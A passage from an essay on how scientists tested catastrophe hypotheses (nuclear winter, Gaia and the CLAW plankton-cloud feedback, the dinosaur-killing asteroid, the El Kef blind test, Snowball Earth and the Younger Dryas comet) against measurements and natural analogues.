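Robock and colleagues call Wagman's results "very similar" to their own. Scouras and colleagues place them between the two sides, which seems fairer. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the Livermore group showed what might happen to the soot if firestorms formed, but did not estimate how likely firestorms were. Reisner's group thought them very unlikely even with a great deal of fuel, though it had considered only small bombs.

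### Fuel and firestorms

The estimate of 5 million tonnes looks high compared with the 1983 estimate. Toon's team assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima. A hundred such fires would cover 1,300 square kilometres, so they would have to produce almost 4 kilograms of soot per square metre. In the TTAPS baseline, city centres produced a little over 1 kilogram of smoke per square metre, and outer districts half a kilogram. One reason for the difference is that Toon's team estimated fuel from population density, and South Asian cities are very crowded. But a crowded district doesn't necessarily contain proportionately more wood and plastic. Reisner's group used surveys of the materials in particular places, which is a better method if those places resemble the likely targets. Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected that the places surveyed did not resemble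 them.

Past firestorms are only a rough guide to whether a nuclear explosion would cause one. Levi and Rothman report that about 5% of the fire-bomb raids of the Second World War caused firestorms, and that the plume over Hamburg rose to an estimated 13 kilometres. A nuclear explosion ignites a large area at once, which might make a firestorm more likely than in an ordinary raid. But it also knocks buildings down, and the rubble may smother the fire. Firestorms form more easily in light winds and on flat ground, so the effect of the same bomb could depend on the day's weather.

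How often firestorms form matters more for a small war than for a large one. In Malone's summer simulations, a large quantity of smoke could lift itself above the rain even if it started well below the stratosphere. A few million tonnes could not, and would probably need a firestorm to carry them most of the way. If firestorms are rare, the prediction for a war between India and Pakistan will largely fail, but the one for a war between the United States and Russia might still hold.

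Modern models give fairly similar results for what happens once a lot of soot is high in the atmosphere. In 2007, Robock's group simulated a large war by placing 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, and the planet in its model cooled by 7 to 8 degrees for several years. Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated this in 2019 with a much more detailed model, which removed the soot faster but produced greater cooling in the first few years. These results are good evidence about the effect of that much soot, but no evidence that a war would produce it, because both groups chose the amount in advance.

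A better climate model therefore can't settle the argument. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still lists among the main uncertainties the fuel in cities, how fires spread, how high smoke rises and how much of it rain removes. The Livermore group named most of these in 1983. Researchers can reduce these uncertainties by surveying what cities contain and by measuring the smoke from large fires, as they did when Kuwait's oil wells burned in 1991.

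## Measurements and natural analogues

A natural analogue is a real event that resembles part of a hypothesised process and that scientists can measure. The Kuwait fires were an analogue for part of nuclear winter, though only loosely "natural", because Iraqi soldiers lit them on purpose. An analogue can't test the predicted effects of a whole nuclear war, but it may show whether one step in the process works as the modellers think.

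### Kuwait, 1991

In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Carl Sagan warned that smoke from months of burning might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the possible result to the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which led to a "year without a summer" in Europe and North America. The physicist Fred Singer disagreed with him on television, saying he expected the smoke to rise about 900 metres and rain to wash it out within three to five days.

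Iraqi troops went on to set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters did not put out the last one until November. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke studied the smoke from aircraft that spring, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day, and published their results in Science in 1992. The fires emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, and over parts of the Gulf the smoke absorbed 75–80% of the sunlight. But it rose no higher than about 6 kilometres, far below the stratosphere, and stayed in the air for only a few days. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the global effects were probably insignificant, because the fires had produced fewer particles than expected and the smoke was also paler, lower and shorter-lived.

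Sagan later listed his warning among his mistakes. He wrote that noon had been pitch black and that temperatures over the Gulf had dropped by 4 to 6 degrees, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared. Singer was right about the outcome, though the smoke rose several times higher than he had predicted.

The last step of the chain therefore worked, at least locally: dark smoke shaded the ground and the ground cooled. Sagan went wrong about height. He had expected the smoke to keep rising, and there was already some reason to doubt this. In the Los Alamos simulations of the 1980s, even 5 million tonnes of smoke released in July failed to lift itself clear of the rain. Kuwait's fires can't have had more than a few tens of thousands of tonnes of soot in the air at once. (The comparison is rough, because Malone's group spread its smoke over continents, and a concentrated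 plume heats up more.)

Burning oil wells are a poor stand-in for a burning city. The wells were hundreds of separate fires scattered across a desert, so their heat never combined into one large column of rising air. They burned for months, whereas a city would release most of its heat within hours or days. Some also released salty water with the oil, which made the smoke paler and helped clouds remove it. However, burning oil usually makes sootier smoke than burning wood, which should have favoured Sagan's prediction.

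### Smoke that kept rising

A better test of whether smoke can lift itself came on 12 August 2017, when thunderclouds created by forest fires in British Columbia carried roughly 300,000 tonnes of smoke to a height of about 12 kilometres, in the lower stratosphere. Over the next two months, satellites tracked the smoke as it rose to 23 kilometres. Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Brian Toon and Alan Robock, reported in Science in 2019 that their model reproduced this rise if 2% of the smoke was black carbon, the part that absorbs the most sunlight.

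That is only about 6,000 tonnes, an amount the Kuwait fires gave off in two days. But the Canadian smoke started above the rain, so the sun could heat it for months instead of days.

The smoke's lifetime was also 40% shorter than in a standard model. Yu's group concluded that chemical reactions were destroying the organic matter that made up most of the smoke. Scouras and colleagues note that nearly all nuclear winter studies leave out organic matter, on the assumption that such reactions would remove it. The 2017 plume partly supports that assumption, although the organic matter took months to disappear.

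Around New Year 2020, bushfires in south-eastern Australia sent up at least as much smoke. One mass of it, about 1,000 kilometres across, began to rotate, held together for about three months and rose to an altitude of about 35 kilometres.

| Event | Steps it tests | Result | What it leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuwait, 1991 | Plume rise; lifting by sunlight from low altitude; cooling under smoke | Smoke stayed below about 6 km; strong cooling nearby and none detected worldwide | City fuel, firestorms, millions of tonnes of soot |
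| British Columbia, 2017 | Plume rise; lifting by sunlight from high altitude; survival in the stratosphere | Rose from 12 to 23 km and lasted more than eight months | City fuel, global cooling |
| Australia, 2019–20 | The same | Rose to about 35 km | The same |

These plumes are good evidence for a step that modellers had mostly studied only on computers, but they are not evidence of how much a war would cool the planet. The 5 million tonnes of soot in the India–Pakistan simulations is about 800 times the black carbon in the Canadian plume. The plumes also don't show that a burning city would build the same kind of thundercloud, which depends on the weather as well as the fire. The National Academies accept that intense fires can push material into the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere. But they warn that even past city fires may be poor guides, since building materials, city layouts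 and fire safety standards have changed.

### When a failed analogue counts

A failed analogue refutes a hypothesis if the hypothesis, applied to the analogue's own conditions, implies something that doesn't happen. The Kuwait fires released 3,400 tonnes of soot a day at low altitude without cooling the globe, but the nuclear winter models had not implied that they would. In March 1991 Richard Small, who had earlier studied fires around military targets, argued in Nature that the effects would not be global. Two months later, modellers at the British Meteorological Office calculated a daytime cooling of about 10 degrees within 200 kilometres of the fires, and little effect on the Asian monsoon. The fires did refute the assumption that their smoke would rise on its own to the stratosphere, and anyone who had relied on the same assumption for burning cities had to defend it again.

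It would be much more damaging if a firestorm in a densely built city, in ordinary weather, produced black smoke that stayed low and soon rained out. One such fire might be due to chance, but several would undermine the prediction for a war between India and Pakistan, though not necessarily for a much larger war.

This reasoning makes it easy for defenders to dismiss unfavourable evidence, since no analogue is exactly like the real thing. Oil wells do differ from cities, but the differences were just as plain in January 1991, when Sagan issued his warning. Popper advised agreeing beforehand on what would count as a refutation. Researchers could do that now by stating how high they expect smoke from the next great urban fire to rise, given its fuel and the weather, and which claims they will give up if it doesn't rise that high.

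### Does life hold carbon dioxide steady?

For Gaia, scientists can measure the Earth itself and don't need a stand-in. Kirchner treated the rise in carbon dioxide since the Industrial Revolution as a disturbance that a self-regulating planet ought to resist. By the time he wrote, the gas had risen from about 275 parts per million to 370, or by 35%. (It has since passed 420.)

Plants on land take in about 120 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and plants, animals and microbes breathe out about as much. The extra carbon dioxide had shifted this balance by 2 or 3 billion tonnes a year, or 1.7–2.5% of the total. The ocean takes in about 90 billion tonnes a year, mainly through physics and chemistry rather than biology, and its uptake had grown by 1.8 billion tonnes, or 2%. Kirchner argued that if life were the regulator, the land should have responded much more strongly than the sea.

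These percentages make the response look weaker than it was. Kirchner calculates that a shift of 3–4% in the combined flows would have prevented the rise in carbon dioxide, and the shift he reports, about 2%, is more than half of that. Land and sea together were removing roughly half of what people emitted, though the ocean accounted for nearly half of that removal. His figures refute the claim that life tightly regulates carbon dioxide over a century or two, but they don't rule out that it damps the change somewhat.

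Kirchner's second test used ice from Vostok in Antarctica, which preserves a record of the air over 400,000 years. Carbon dioxide and methane, both of which living things release, were scarcer in ice ages and more plentiful in warm periods. If these gases are a thermostat, he wrote, it is "hooked up backwards", because both trap heat and so made the cold periods colder and the warm ones warmer.

Timothy Lenton and David Wilkinson replied to an earlier version of these criticisms in *Developing the Gaia theory* (2003). Besides objecting that Gaia concerns billions of years, they argued that counting the positive and negative feedbacks is pointless because only their combined effect matters. Kirchner agreed, and pointed to a 1989 estimate of that effect by Daniel Lashof. Lashof calculated that each degree of warming causes a further 0.08 to 0.44 degrees through biological feedbacks, and 0.17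 to 0.77 degrees through physical ones (water vapour, clouds, snow and ice). At the middle of the physical range, an initial change of 1 degree grows to 1.9 degrees. Adding the middle of the biological range raises this to 3.7 degrees. The extra plant growth that carbon dioxide causes, which Gaia's supporters might have hoped would strongly limit warming, offset only 0.02 degrees per degree of warming.

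The ranges are wide (their upper ends add up to more than 1, which would mean a runaway feedback), and Kirchner accepted that Lashof's estimates might not be final. But they were the right kind of evidence, because they addressed the net effect that Lenton and Wilkinson had asked about.

He was less convincing on timescale. He argued that temperature and carbon dioxide had peaked together for 300 million years, so the thermostat must have worked backwards all that time. But they would also have peaked together if volcanoes had raised carbon dioxide and life had slowly pulled it down again, and in that case life would have been stabilising the climate. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what started each change and what ended it.

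Lenton and Wilkinson also thought the ice-age swings were consistent with Gaia, since many complex systems pass through transitions dominated by positive feedback. Kirchner replied that one might as well say a drunk driver is regulating the path of his truck as it bounces off the parked cars on either side. Kirchner's argument is stronger, because if steady periods support Gaia and violent swings are consistent with it, the climate record can't count against it.

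### Plankton and clouds

In an essay on Gaia's history, Lovelock (2003) recalled a stage at which the theory lacked plausible control mechanisms. One of the most specific proposals for such a mechanism is in Charlson, Lovelock and colleagues (1987), *Oceanic phytoplankton, atmospheric sulphur, cloud albedo and climate*. People call it the CLAW hypothesis, after the initials of its four authors, and it works like this:

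1. Many kinds of plankton make a sulphur compound that helps them to cope with salt. It breaks down into a gas, dimethyl sulphide, some of which escapes from the sea.
2. In the air, the gas turns into tiny particles of sulphate.
3. Water vapour condenses on these particles, so more of them means more cloud droplets.
4. A cloud with more droplets is whiter and reflects more sunlight, which cools the sea below.
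5. The cooler or dimmer conditions reduce the plankton's output of the gas. If warmth and bright sun increase it, the loop is a negative feedback.

The fourth step follows from geometry. If a fixed amount of water forms *N* droplets, their total surface area grows with the cube root of *N*. With 30% more droplets, the surface area grows by about 9%, and the clouds reflect more sunlight. Charlson and colleagues calculated that 30% more droplets in the low and middle-level clouds over the oceans would cool the planet by 1.3 degrees, about a third of the warming that scientists then expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

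They compared these clouds to the white daisies of Daisyworld. They also addressed the evolutionary objection, which asks why plankton would evolve a trait that benefits elephants and giraffes. They answered that protection from salt came first and any effect on the climate was accidental. They considered the fifth step the weakest, because they did not know how a change in the clouds would affect the plankton's output, or even whether it would raise or lower it.

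The proposal prompted chemists, biologists and cloud physicists to take measurements at sea. At Cape Grim, a clean-air station in Tasmania, dimethyl sulphide, sulphate and the particles that seed clouds all peaked in summer and fell in winter, as the hypothesis required. Over the tropical South Atlantic and the north-east Pacific, dimethyl sulphide accounted statistically for 40–50% of the variation in cloud-seeding particles. *The CLAW hypothesis*, a review published twenty years after the proposal, credited many papers with confirming details of individual links.

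In 2011, Quinn and Bates published *The case against climate regulation via oceanic phytoplankton sulphur emissions*. Both had been doctoral students of Robert Charlson, the first of the hypothesis's four authors. They accepted much of the fieldwork but asked how strongly each step in the loop responds to the one before. The loop can regulate the climate only if every step responds strongly, and they found that every step responds weakly.

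Charlson's group had assumed that sea salt was not a major source of cloud droplets, because there seemed to be at most about one salt particle per cubic centimetre at cloud height. Later researchers, with instruments that could analyse much smaller particles, found up to 100 particles containing salt per cubic centimetre over the Southern Ocean. In the south-east Pacific, others evaporated cloud droplets and found that 60% of the residues were sea salt. Bursting bubbles also throw organic matter from the sea into the air. With so many other particles present, extra sulphur makes little difference. In one model, each 1% increase in dimethyl sulphide increased cloud-seeding particles by 0.07% in the southern summer and 0.02% in the northern summer.

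Much of the sulphate also forms high in the atmosphere and may drift thousands of kilometres before it sinks into low clouds, so plankton don't necessarily shade themselves. Smaller droplets also evaporate faster, which can shrink the cloud and offset its extra whiteness. The fifth step was also weak. In one simulation, the warming from a 50% rise in carbon dioxide increased the output of the gas by about 1% and the number of cloud-seeding particles by at most 0.1%. By Charlson's original calculation, that would cool the planet by about four thousandths of a degree.

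Quinn and Bates concluded that it was "time to retire the CLAW hypothesis", which they also called visionary. This verdict is much harder to dispute than the one from Kuwait, because researchers had measured the gas, particles and clouds themselves rather than an analogue. But the estimates of how strongly the steps respond still come from models, and not everybody has accepted the retirement. Jackson and Gabric (2022), in *Climate Change Impacts on the Marine Cycling of Biogenic Sulfur*, found no general consensus on whether the hypothesis holds globally. They cite a comparison of four climate models in which emissions of the gas have risen since 1980 in two and fallen in the other two. Models that disagree about the direction of the change can't show that the hypothesis holds, and they are only weak evidence against it.

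Plankton may still affect clouds even if they don't regulate the climate. Quinn and Bates thought that organic matter in sea spray might link plankton to clouds more directly than sulphur does. Researchers found this material partly because they were testing the sulphur hypothesis.

### One record, three readings

Scientists also looked for the plankton's sulphur in Antarctic ice, and their conclusions changed twice, as Goto-Azuma, Hirabayashi and colleagues (2019) recount in *Reduced marine phytoplankton sulphur emissions in the Southern Ocean during the past seven glacials*. The first studies at Vostok found that ice from cold periods contained more sulphate and more of a related compound that comes only from dimethyl sulphide. This suggested that plankton gave off more sulphur when the world was cold, which would have cooled it further. Kirchner relied on this interpretation when he listed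 dimethyl sulphide among the feedbacks that amplify temperature changes.

Later teams noted that less snow falls in an ice age. The same amount of sulphate then settles into less ice, so its concentration rises even if the plankton behave no differently. Halving the snowfall, for example, doubles the concentration. Measurements of the related compound had also been misleading, because some of it escapes from the snow after it lands. When researchers at two other Antarctic sites calculated the amount landing per year, they found hardly any change between warm and cold periods, which suggests there was no feedback in either direction.

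Goto-Azuma and colleagues then analysed a 720,000-year ice record from Dome Fuji and questioned whether all the sulphate came from plankton. Ice ages were dusty, and some dust contains gypsum, a mineral made of calcium and sulphate. They estimated the gypsum from the calcium in the ice and subtracted its sulphate. The remaining sulphate was lower in cold periods. Less sulphur in the cold would mean fewer bright clouds and less cooling, so the feedback would now run in the direction that Charlson and colleagues had hoped for.

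This result depends on how much sulphate the dust contained. It holds if the dust carried more than 1.2 grams of sulphate for every gram of calcium and fails if it carried less. Pure gypsum contains 2.4 grams, but nobody knows the composition of the source regions in South America well enough to be sure what the dust carried. The result also applies only to the waters nearest Antarctica, and it gives the direction of the feedback but not its strength. Quinn and Bates's objection therefore remains valid. Kirchner's use of the sulphur record as a refutation fails, but his evidence from carbon dioxide and methane is unaffected.

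### Did the evidence refute Gaia?

Toby Tyrrell, an oceanographer at Southampton, weighed the evidence on Gaia as a whole in his 2013 book *On Gaia* and concluded that parts of the idea were right but Gaia itself was wrong. He accepted that life and its surroundings shape each other, but treated this as a rival hypothesis to Gaia. He had earlier coined the term "biotic plunder" for populations stabilising because they run short of what they need. Kirchner's example is plankton, which strip the surface water of so many nutrients that most of the open ocean is close to a desert.

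Wilkinson disputed Tyrrell's verdict in his review of *On Gaia*, after showing Tyrrell a draft to make sure it represented him fairly. His main complaint was that Tyrrell had unfairly defined Gaia to exclude the part that scientists had come to accept, and then called that part a competing theory. When Lovelock began, many scientists thought that geology and chemistry alone determined conditions on the Earth, and Tyrrell himself says that hardly any do now.

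The two also disagreed about whether the Earth would count as Gaian if it had survived by luck. Tyrrell thought it would not, while Wilkinson thought it would for practical purposes. Life has large effects on the Earth, and the Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years, so Wilkinson inferred that the feedbacks must on the whole have been stabilising, with life playing a major part. He compared the result to an old shower whose temperature wanders but never quite scalds or freezes anyone.

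The long survival of life shows that conditions never became too extreme for it, but not that life kept them stable. Physical processes could have done that while life sometimes made matters worse. Kirchner had raised the possibility that the climate stayed fairly stable in spite of life's feedbacks. Wilkinson therefore needs evidence about the feedbacks themselves. He and Tyrrell both thought the evidence inconclusive on whether living planets tend to regulate themselves, though Tyrrell guessed that they don't and Wilkinson that they do, at least to some extent.

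Wilkinson preferred to treat Gaia as an explanatory framework like Darwinism, which contains several theories and which people judge by its overall usefulness. That is a reasonable way to describe a research programme, but it means that no single measurement, whether of carbon uptake, ice or clouds, could disprove Gaia. Supporters who take this view therefore can't cite such measurements as proof that Gaia is true.

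## Traces of past events: asteroid impact, Snowball Earth and the Younger Dryas

Hypotheses about sudden global catastrophes are easier to test than a framework like Gaia, because each catastrophe should have left traces in rocks of the same age worldwide. Geologists have looked for such traces of an asteroid impact, a frozen planet and a comet strike, with very different results.

### A centimetre of clay

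Near Gubbio in Italy, about a centimetre of clay separates limestone of the Cretaceous period, the last age of the dinosaurs, from limestone of the next period. The older limestone is full of the shells of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures. Luis Alvarez noted in Physics Today (1987) that the larger shells, about a millimetre across, disappear abruptly at the base of the clay. His son Walter, a geologist, had wondered how fast this change happened and how long the clay took to form, according to *The Day the Mesozoic Died*.

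The Alvarezes and two nuclear chemists tried to answer the second question by measuring iridium. The metal is scarce in the Earth's crust, probably because most of it sank into the core, but it is much more common in meteorites. Dust from meteorites constantly settles on the sea floor. If the dust falls at a steady rate, a layer with more iridium took longer to form.

In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (1980), Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues measured 28 elements in 12 samples from Gubbio. Twenty-seven varied in much the same way, but iridium rose about thirtyfold at the boundary. In further samples, iridium held steady at a background of 0.3 parts per billion, peaked at 9.1 in the boundary clay, and returned to background within a metre above it.

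They then tried to explain the jump without a catastrophe.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clay always collects iridium | Two clay seams slightly lower down | No detectable iridium |
| Something odd happened in Italy | Boundary clay in Denmark and New Zealand | Increases of about 160-fold and 20-fold |
| The iridium came out of seawater | Water from off the California coast | A shallow Danish sea would have held at most about a twentieth of what was needed |
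| A nearby star exploded | Plutonium-244, and the ratio of iridium's two isotopes | No plutonium, and an ordinary ratio |

The team tested the exploding star explanation most carefully, although they put the odds of a close enough explosion at about one in a billion. Such an explosion should also have produced plutonium-244, about half of which would still be in the clay. The team found none, using a method that would have detected a tenth of the expected amount. Iridium from another star might have had an isotope ratio up to twice the normal one, but the ratio in the clay was within 1.5% of normal, so the iridium almost certainly came from the solar system.

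They could not rule out that ocean currents had carried away ordinary clay and left the iridium-bearing grains behind, in both Italy and Denmark at just the right moment, but they called this explanation "too contrived".

### How big was the asteroid?

The amount of iridium gives an estimate of the asteroid's mass:

mass = iridium per square centimetre × area of the Earth ÷ share of iridium in a meteorite

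The team calculated the asteroid's mass from two figures: 8 billionths of a gram of iridium on each square centimetre of the Earth's surface, and half a part per million of iridium in a typical meteorite. These gave 74 billion tonnes for the debris that spread around the world. To estimate what share of the total this was, the team used the 1883 eruption of the volcano Krakatoa, when about 22% of the material thrown up stayed in the stratosphere. Dividing by 0.22 gives 340 billion tonnes, the mass of an asteroid about 6.6 kilometres across. Alvarez and colleagues admitted that they used the Krakatoa figure only because they had no other.

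They also estimated the asteroid's diameter from the thickness of the clay. Assuming that the clay was fallen dust and that an asteroid throws up 60 times its own mass of rock, they got 7.5 kilometres. An astronomical estimate gave about 10 kilometres, because asteroids of at least that size hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, about as often as great extinctions occur. Finally, they calculated that such an impact would have raised about a thousand times as much dust as Krakatoa, more than enough to stop photosynthesis.

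This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Diameter varies with the cube root of mass, so a tenfold error in the mass changes the diameter by a factor of only 2.2. The Danish clay had ten times as much iridium as the Italian, but the diameter calculated from it was still 14 kilometres. The iridium and clay estimates both use the Krakatoa figure, and the astronomical estimate assumes that impacts also caused the other great extinctions. Still, the iridium could easily have implied a body 1 kilometre across, with a thousandth of the mass, which would have counted heavily against the hypothesis.

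The team proposed that dust darkened the sky for several years, plants stopped growing and food chains collapsed. Land plants could regrow from seeds and roots, and small animals could live on insects and decaying vegetation. Few or no land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived.

### Quartz, a crater and a rival

The hypothesis predicted that the boundary clay would differ chemically from the clay above and below it, and the team had already confirmed this in Denmark. It also predicted a crater about 200 kilometres wide. The team thought there was a two-thirds chance that the asteroid had landed in the ocean, in which case scientists might never find the crater.

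Magnetic dating in New Mexico suggested that dinosaurs had outlived the plankton, which a sudden catastrophe could not easily explain. Alvarez and colleagues wrote that the hypothesis required this apparent gap to be a mistake. Popper would probably have liked this prediction best, because further dating could refute it. The team's claims about the other great extinctions were harder to refute. They recommended looking for iridium from those extinctions, but added that an icy comet might have killed the animals without leaving any. Nobody has yet tied any of those extinctions securely to an impact.

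In 1981 Charles Orth and colleagues found the iridium in New Mexico, in rock that had formed in a freshwater swamp, so seawater could not have put it there. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues examined the boundary clay in Montana and found quartz with crossing sets of microscopic planes, which form under enormous sudden pressure. Geologists knew this pattern from impact craters and nuclear test sites, but not from volcanoes.

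The crater is under Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, near the town of Chicxulub. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, oil company geologists had noticed a buried circular structure there in the late 1970s but had said little about it. Others traced what looked like tsunami debris in Texas back towards the Gulf of Mexico and linked it to the structure in 1990. Estimates of the crater's width ranged from 180 to 300 kilometres, which fitted the prediction. The age of melted rock from the crater matched the expected date to within 200,000 years, and later work narrowed the gap to roughly 30,000.

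The main rival explanation was the Deccan Traps, huge lava flows in India that erupted over several hundred thousand years around the same time. Volcanoes can release some iridium, but they could not account for the quartz and the crater. Some geologists accepted the impact but denied that it had caused the extinction. "I'm an impactor, too," the Princeton palaeontologist Gerta Keller told Princeton Alumni Weekly, but she argues that the asteroid struck well before the extinction. The Scientist reported that in Mexico she counted 52 species of foraminifera below the debris from Chicxulub and found all 52 above it. Her critics reply that earthquakes and giant waves after the impact piled up the sediment between the debris and the boundary in hours or days, too quickly for any species to go extinct in that interval.

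Scientists are less sure whether the Indian eruptions made the extinction worse. In 2019 two teams published precise dates for the lava. One found a major pulse of eruptions shortly before the boundary, while the other put about three-quarters of the lava after it. Later eruptions can't have killed the dinosaurs, though they may have slowed the recovery.

### The blind test at El Kef

Species should have died out gradually if volcanoes killed them, and almost at once if an asteroid did. El Kef in Tunisia is a good place to check, because sediment built up so fast there that the boundary clay is about half a metre thick.

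The Dutch geologist Jan Smit reported in 1982 that all but one species of floating foraminifera had died out there at the boundary, within about 50 years. In *Extinction, survivorship and evolution of planktic foraminifera across the Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary*, Keller found extinctions spread from 25 centimetres below the iridium layer to 7 centimetres above it. Fourteen species had disappeared too early for the impact to have killed them, and about ten had survived it.

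At a conference in Snowbird, Utah, in 1988, scientists proposed settling this dispute and one about iridium at Gubbio with blind tests. For Gubbio, six analysts received powder from 16 samples, some of them decoys from other places. Ginsburg, in *Results of Blind Tests to Resolve Controversies*, reported that this settled the matter. The test at El Kef went as follows:

1. In 1992 Tunisian geologists dug trenches about a metre deep and took 60 samples, each about 5 centimetres thick, Ginsburg, Smit and colleagues (1997), in *Blind Sample Test at el Kef*, explain. Smit and Keller, the leading opponents, supervised the collection.
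2. Robert Ginsburg, a geologist in Miami, received a portion of the samples. The test used six, three from below the boundary and three from above.
3. Four specialists with very different views received coded pieces of the same six samples, without knowing their order.
4. Each specialist cleaned the rock, picked out the fossils and listed the species.

The specialists each named between 45 and 59 species in the Cretaceous samples, but only 16 names appeared on all four lists, according to *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera* (Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues, 2018). The specialists had prepared the rock differently and looked at different shells, so nobody could tell how much of the disagreement came from how they named species.

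Both sides found support in the results. In *The Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary stratotype section at El Kef, Tunisia* (1995), Keller, Li and MacLeod called the pattern remarkably similar to the one Keller had found earlier, with some species lost before the boundary, about a third surviving and the rest dying out at or near it. Smit's side pooled the four lists and argued that species missing from one specialist's highest Cretaceous sample generally appeared in another's.

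Smit's argument relies on the Signor–Lipps effect, which makes a sudden extinction look gradual because rare species are easy to miss. If one shell in 300 belongs to a species, a specialist who counts 300 shells has a 37% chance of finding none. If 20 such species all died out on the same day, about seven would seem to have died out earlier. Pooling the counts of all four specialists helps because the chance that all of them would miss a given species is only about 2%. Keller and colleagues themselves report that the species lost across the boundary were rare, together making up less than 20% of the shells.

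But pooling the specialists' lists also introduces a bias. If one specialist misnames a shell, a species that had already vanished can appear to survive right up to the boundary. This is a serious problem when the lists have so few names in common.

The apparent survivors are just as hard to interpret, because currents and burrowing animals can move old shells into younger mud and make a dead species seem to live on. Smit therefore discounted the Cretaceous shells above the boundary. Keller and colleagues replied that the chemistry of several species' shells showed that those shells had grown after the boundary. They also warned that most deep-sea rock is missing layers at the boundary, which makes a gradual extinction look sudden.

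Arenillas (2000), in *An independent test of planktic foraminiferal turnover across the Cretaceous/Paleogene (K/P) boundary*, later reported a much fuller count at El Kef. Of 67 species, 6 disappeared in the last 12 metres below the boundary, 46 disappeared at it, and 15 may have survived. With only six samples, equivalent to those in the blind test, just one species seemed to disappear early. So the blind test used too few samples to be a fair test of gradual decline, whichever species names the specialists used. The full count favours a sudden extinction, though the 15 possible survivors far exceed the one Smit had allowed.

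The test also wasn't very blind, because a specialist can usually tell from the shells which side of the boundary a sample comes from. Ginsburg (1997) was still answering doubts about the test at the end of that year, in *Not so blind El Kef test; reply*.

Al-Sabouni and colleagues designed a better test of naming, using modern shells. They glued 300 shells to each of two slides and had 15 specialists identify them, while others worked from photographs of the same shells. The specialists who used the slides all agreed on at most a quarter of the shells. On average, they matched the most common answer for 77% of the larger shells and 69% of the smaller ones. These disagreements hardly affected estimates of past sea temperature, but they did affect measures of diversity, the kind of result in dispute at El Kef.

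The iridium test worked because everyone accepted how to measure iridium. At El Kef, the two sides had agreed on the samples, but hiding the labels could not make up for their lack of agreement on how to name the fossils, how to treat rare species or what pattern would count as sudden.

### Ice at the equator

The rocks used to test Snowball Earth are more than 600 million years old, and few living things of that age left recognisable remains. Geologists therefore relied on magnetism, and later on volcanic ash.

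The Earth's magnetic field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. When mud settles, its magnetic grains line up with the field, so the rock preserves a record of the latitude where it formed:

tan(tilt of the magnetism) = 2 × tan(latitude)

Rock that formed at 60° latitude should have magnetism tilted 74° from horizontal, and rock that formed at 10° should have a tilt of only 19°. In South Australia, geologists had found glacial debris whose magnetism was almost horizontal, so it had formed in the tropics. It had also formed at sea level, so the ice was not just on high mountains.

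Joseph Kirschvink proposed an explanation in 1992. Once ice had spread close to the tropics, runaway cooling froze the rest of the ocean. Volcanoes kept releasing carbon dioxide, and with hardly any rain or bare rock to remove it, the gas built up until the greenhouse effect melted the ice. In 1998 Paul Hoffman and colleagues added evidence from Namibia, where carbonate rock of a kind that normally forms in warm water lies directly on top of the glacial debris. They interpreted carbon isotopes in the rock as evidence that life in the surface ocean had almost shut down for millions of years.

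Under this account, the ice should have lasted for millions of years and melted everywhere at about the same time. If one continent had thawed 20 million years before another, the hypothesis would have failed. In 1998 geologists had very few good dates to check this. The dates came from zircon, a mineral in volcanic ash whose uranium turns into lead at a known rate.

| Glaciation | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
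| Older | About 717 million years ago | About 660 million years ago, on several continents |
| Younger | Between about 650 and 639 million years ago | About 635 million years ago, in both Namibia and South China |

Ash from Namibia and South China dates the end of the younger glaciation to the same time, within an error of about a million years. A smaller glaciation in Newfoundland, about 580 million years ago, failed the same test because it lasted no more than about 340,000 years, and geologists don't count it as a snowball. The hypothesis could therefore have failed for the two larger glaciations as well. The dates are not precise enough to show that the ice melted everywhere within the same few thousand years.

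A rival hypothesis held that the Earth's axis had been steeply tilted. If the tilt exceeds 54°, the equator gets less sunlight over the year than the poles, so ice could form in the tropics without the ocean freezing over. In 2006 David Evans checked this against ancient salt deposits, which form where the climate is hot and dry. The deposits had formed mostly in the subtropics, as they do today, which is hard to reconcile with such a large tilt.

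This evidence doesn't establish that ice covered the whole ocean. Photosynthetic algae, which need light and liquid water, survived. Some of the glacial deposits also seem to require moving glaciers, which need snow and therefore a source of water vapor. In 2000 William Hyde and colleagues simulated a climate with ice sheets on tropical land and a belt of open sea near the equator. In 2023 Huyue Song and colleagues reported that seaweeds had lived on the sea floor at middle latitudes in South China late in the younger glaciation.

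Supporters of complete ice cover reply that algae could have lived in meltwater ponds on dusty ice. They also argue that the open-water version does not easily explain why the older glaciation lasted 57 million years, because rain and open sea would have removed carbon dioxide faster. Both sides now accept much more of the hypothesis than most geologists did in 1990, and each version makes claims that others can check, as Lakatos would have wanted.

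### A comet at the end of the ice age

The Younger Dryas was a cold spell of about 1,200 years that began roughly 12,800 years ago, as the last ice age was ending. Most climate scientists attribute it to a flood of fresh water from melting ice, which weakened the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. In 2007 Richard Firestone and colleagues proposed that a comet had exploded over North America, causing the cold spell, killing the mammoths and ending the Clovis culture of early hunters. They listed markers in a thin layer of sediment: magnetic grains, tiny spheres, iridium, charcoal, soot, carbon spheres and microscopic diamonds.

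Other laboratories had confirmed the dinosaur layer's iridium within a few years, but they had much less success confirming the comet's markers. In 2009 Todd Surovell and colleagues looked for the magnetic grains and spheres at seven sites and found no peak at the expected level. François Paquay and colleagues could not find the iridium. In 2010 Tyrone Daulton and colleagues concluded that earlier workers had mistaken thin sheets of ordinary carbon for diamonds, and Andrew Scott and colleagues matched the carbon spheres to fungi.

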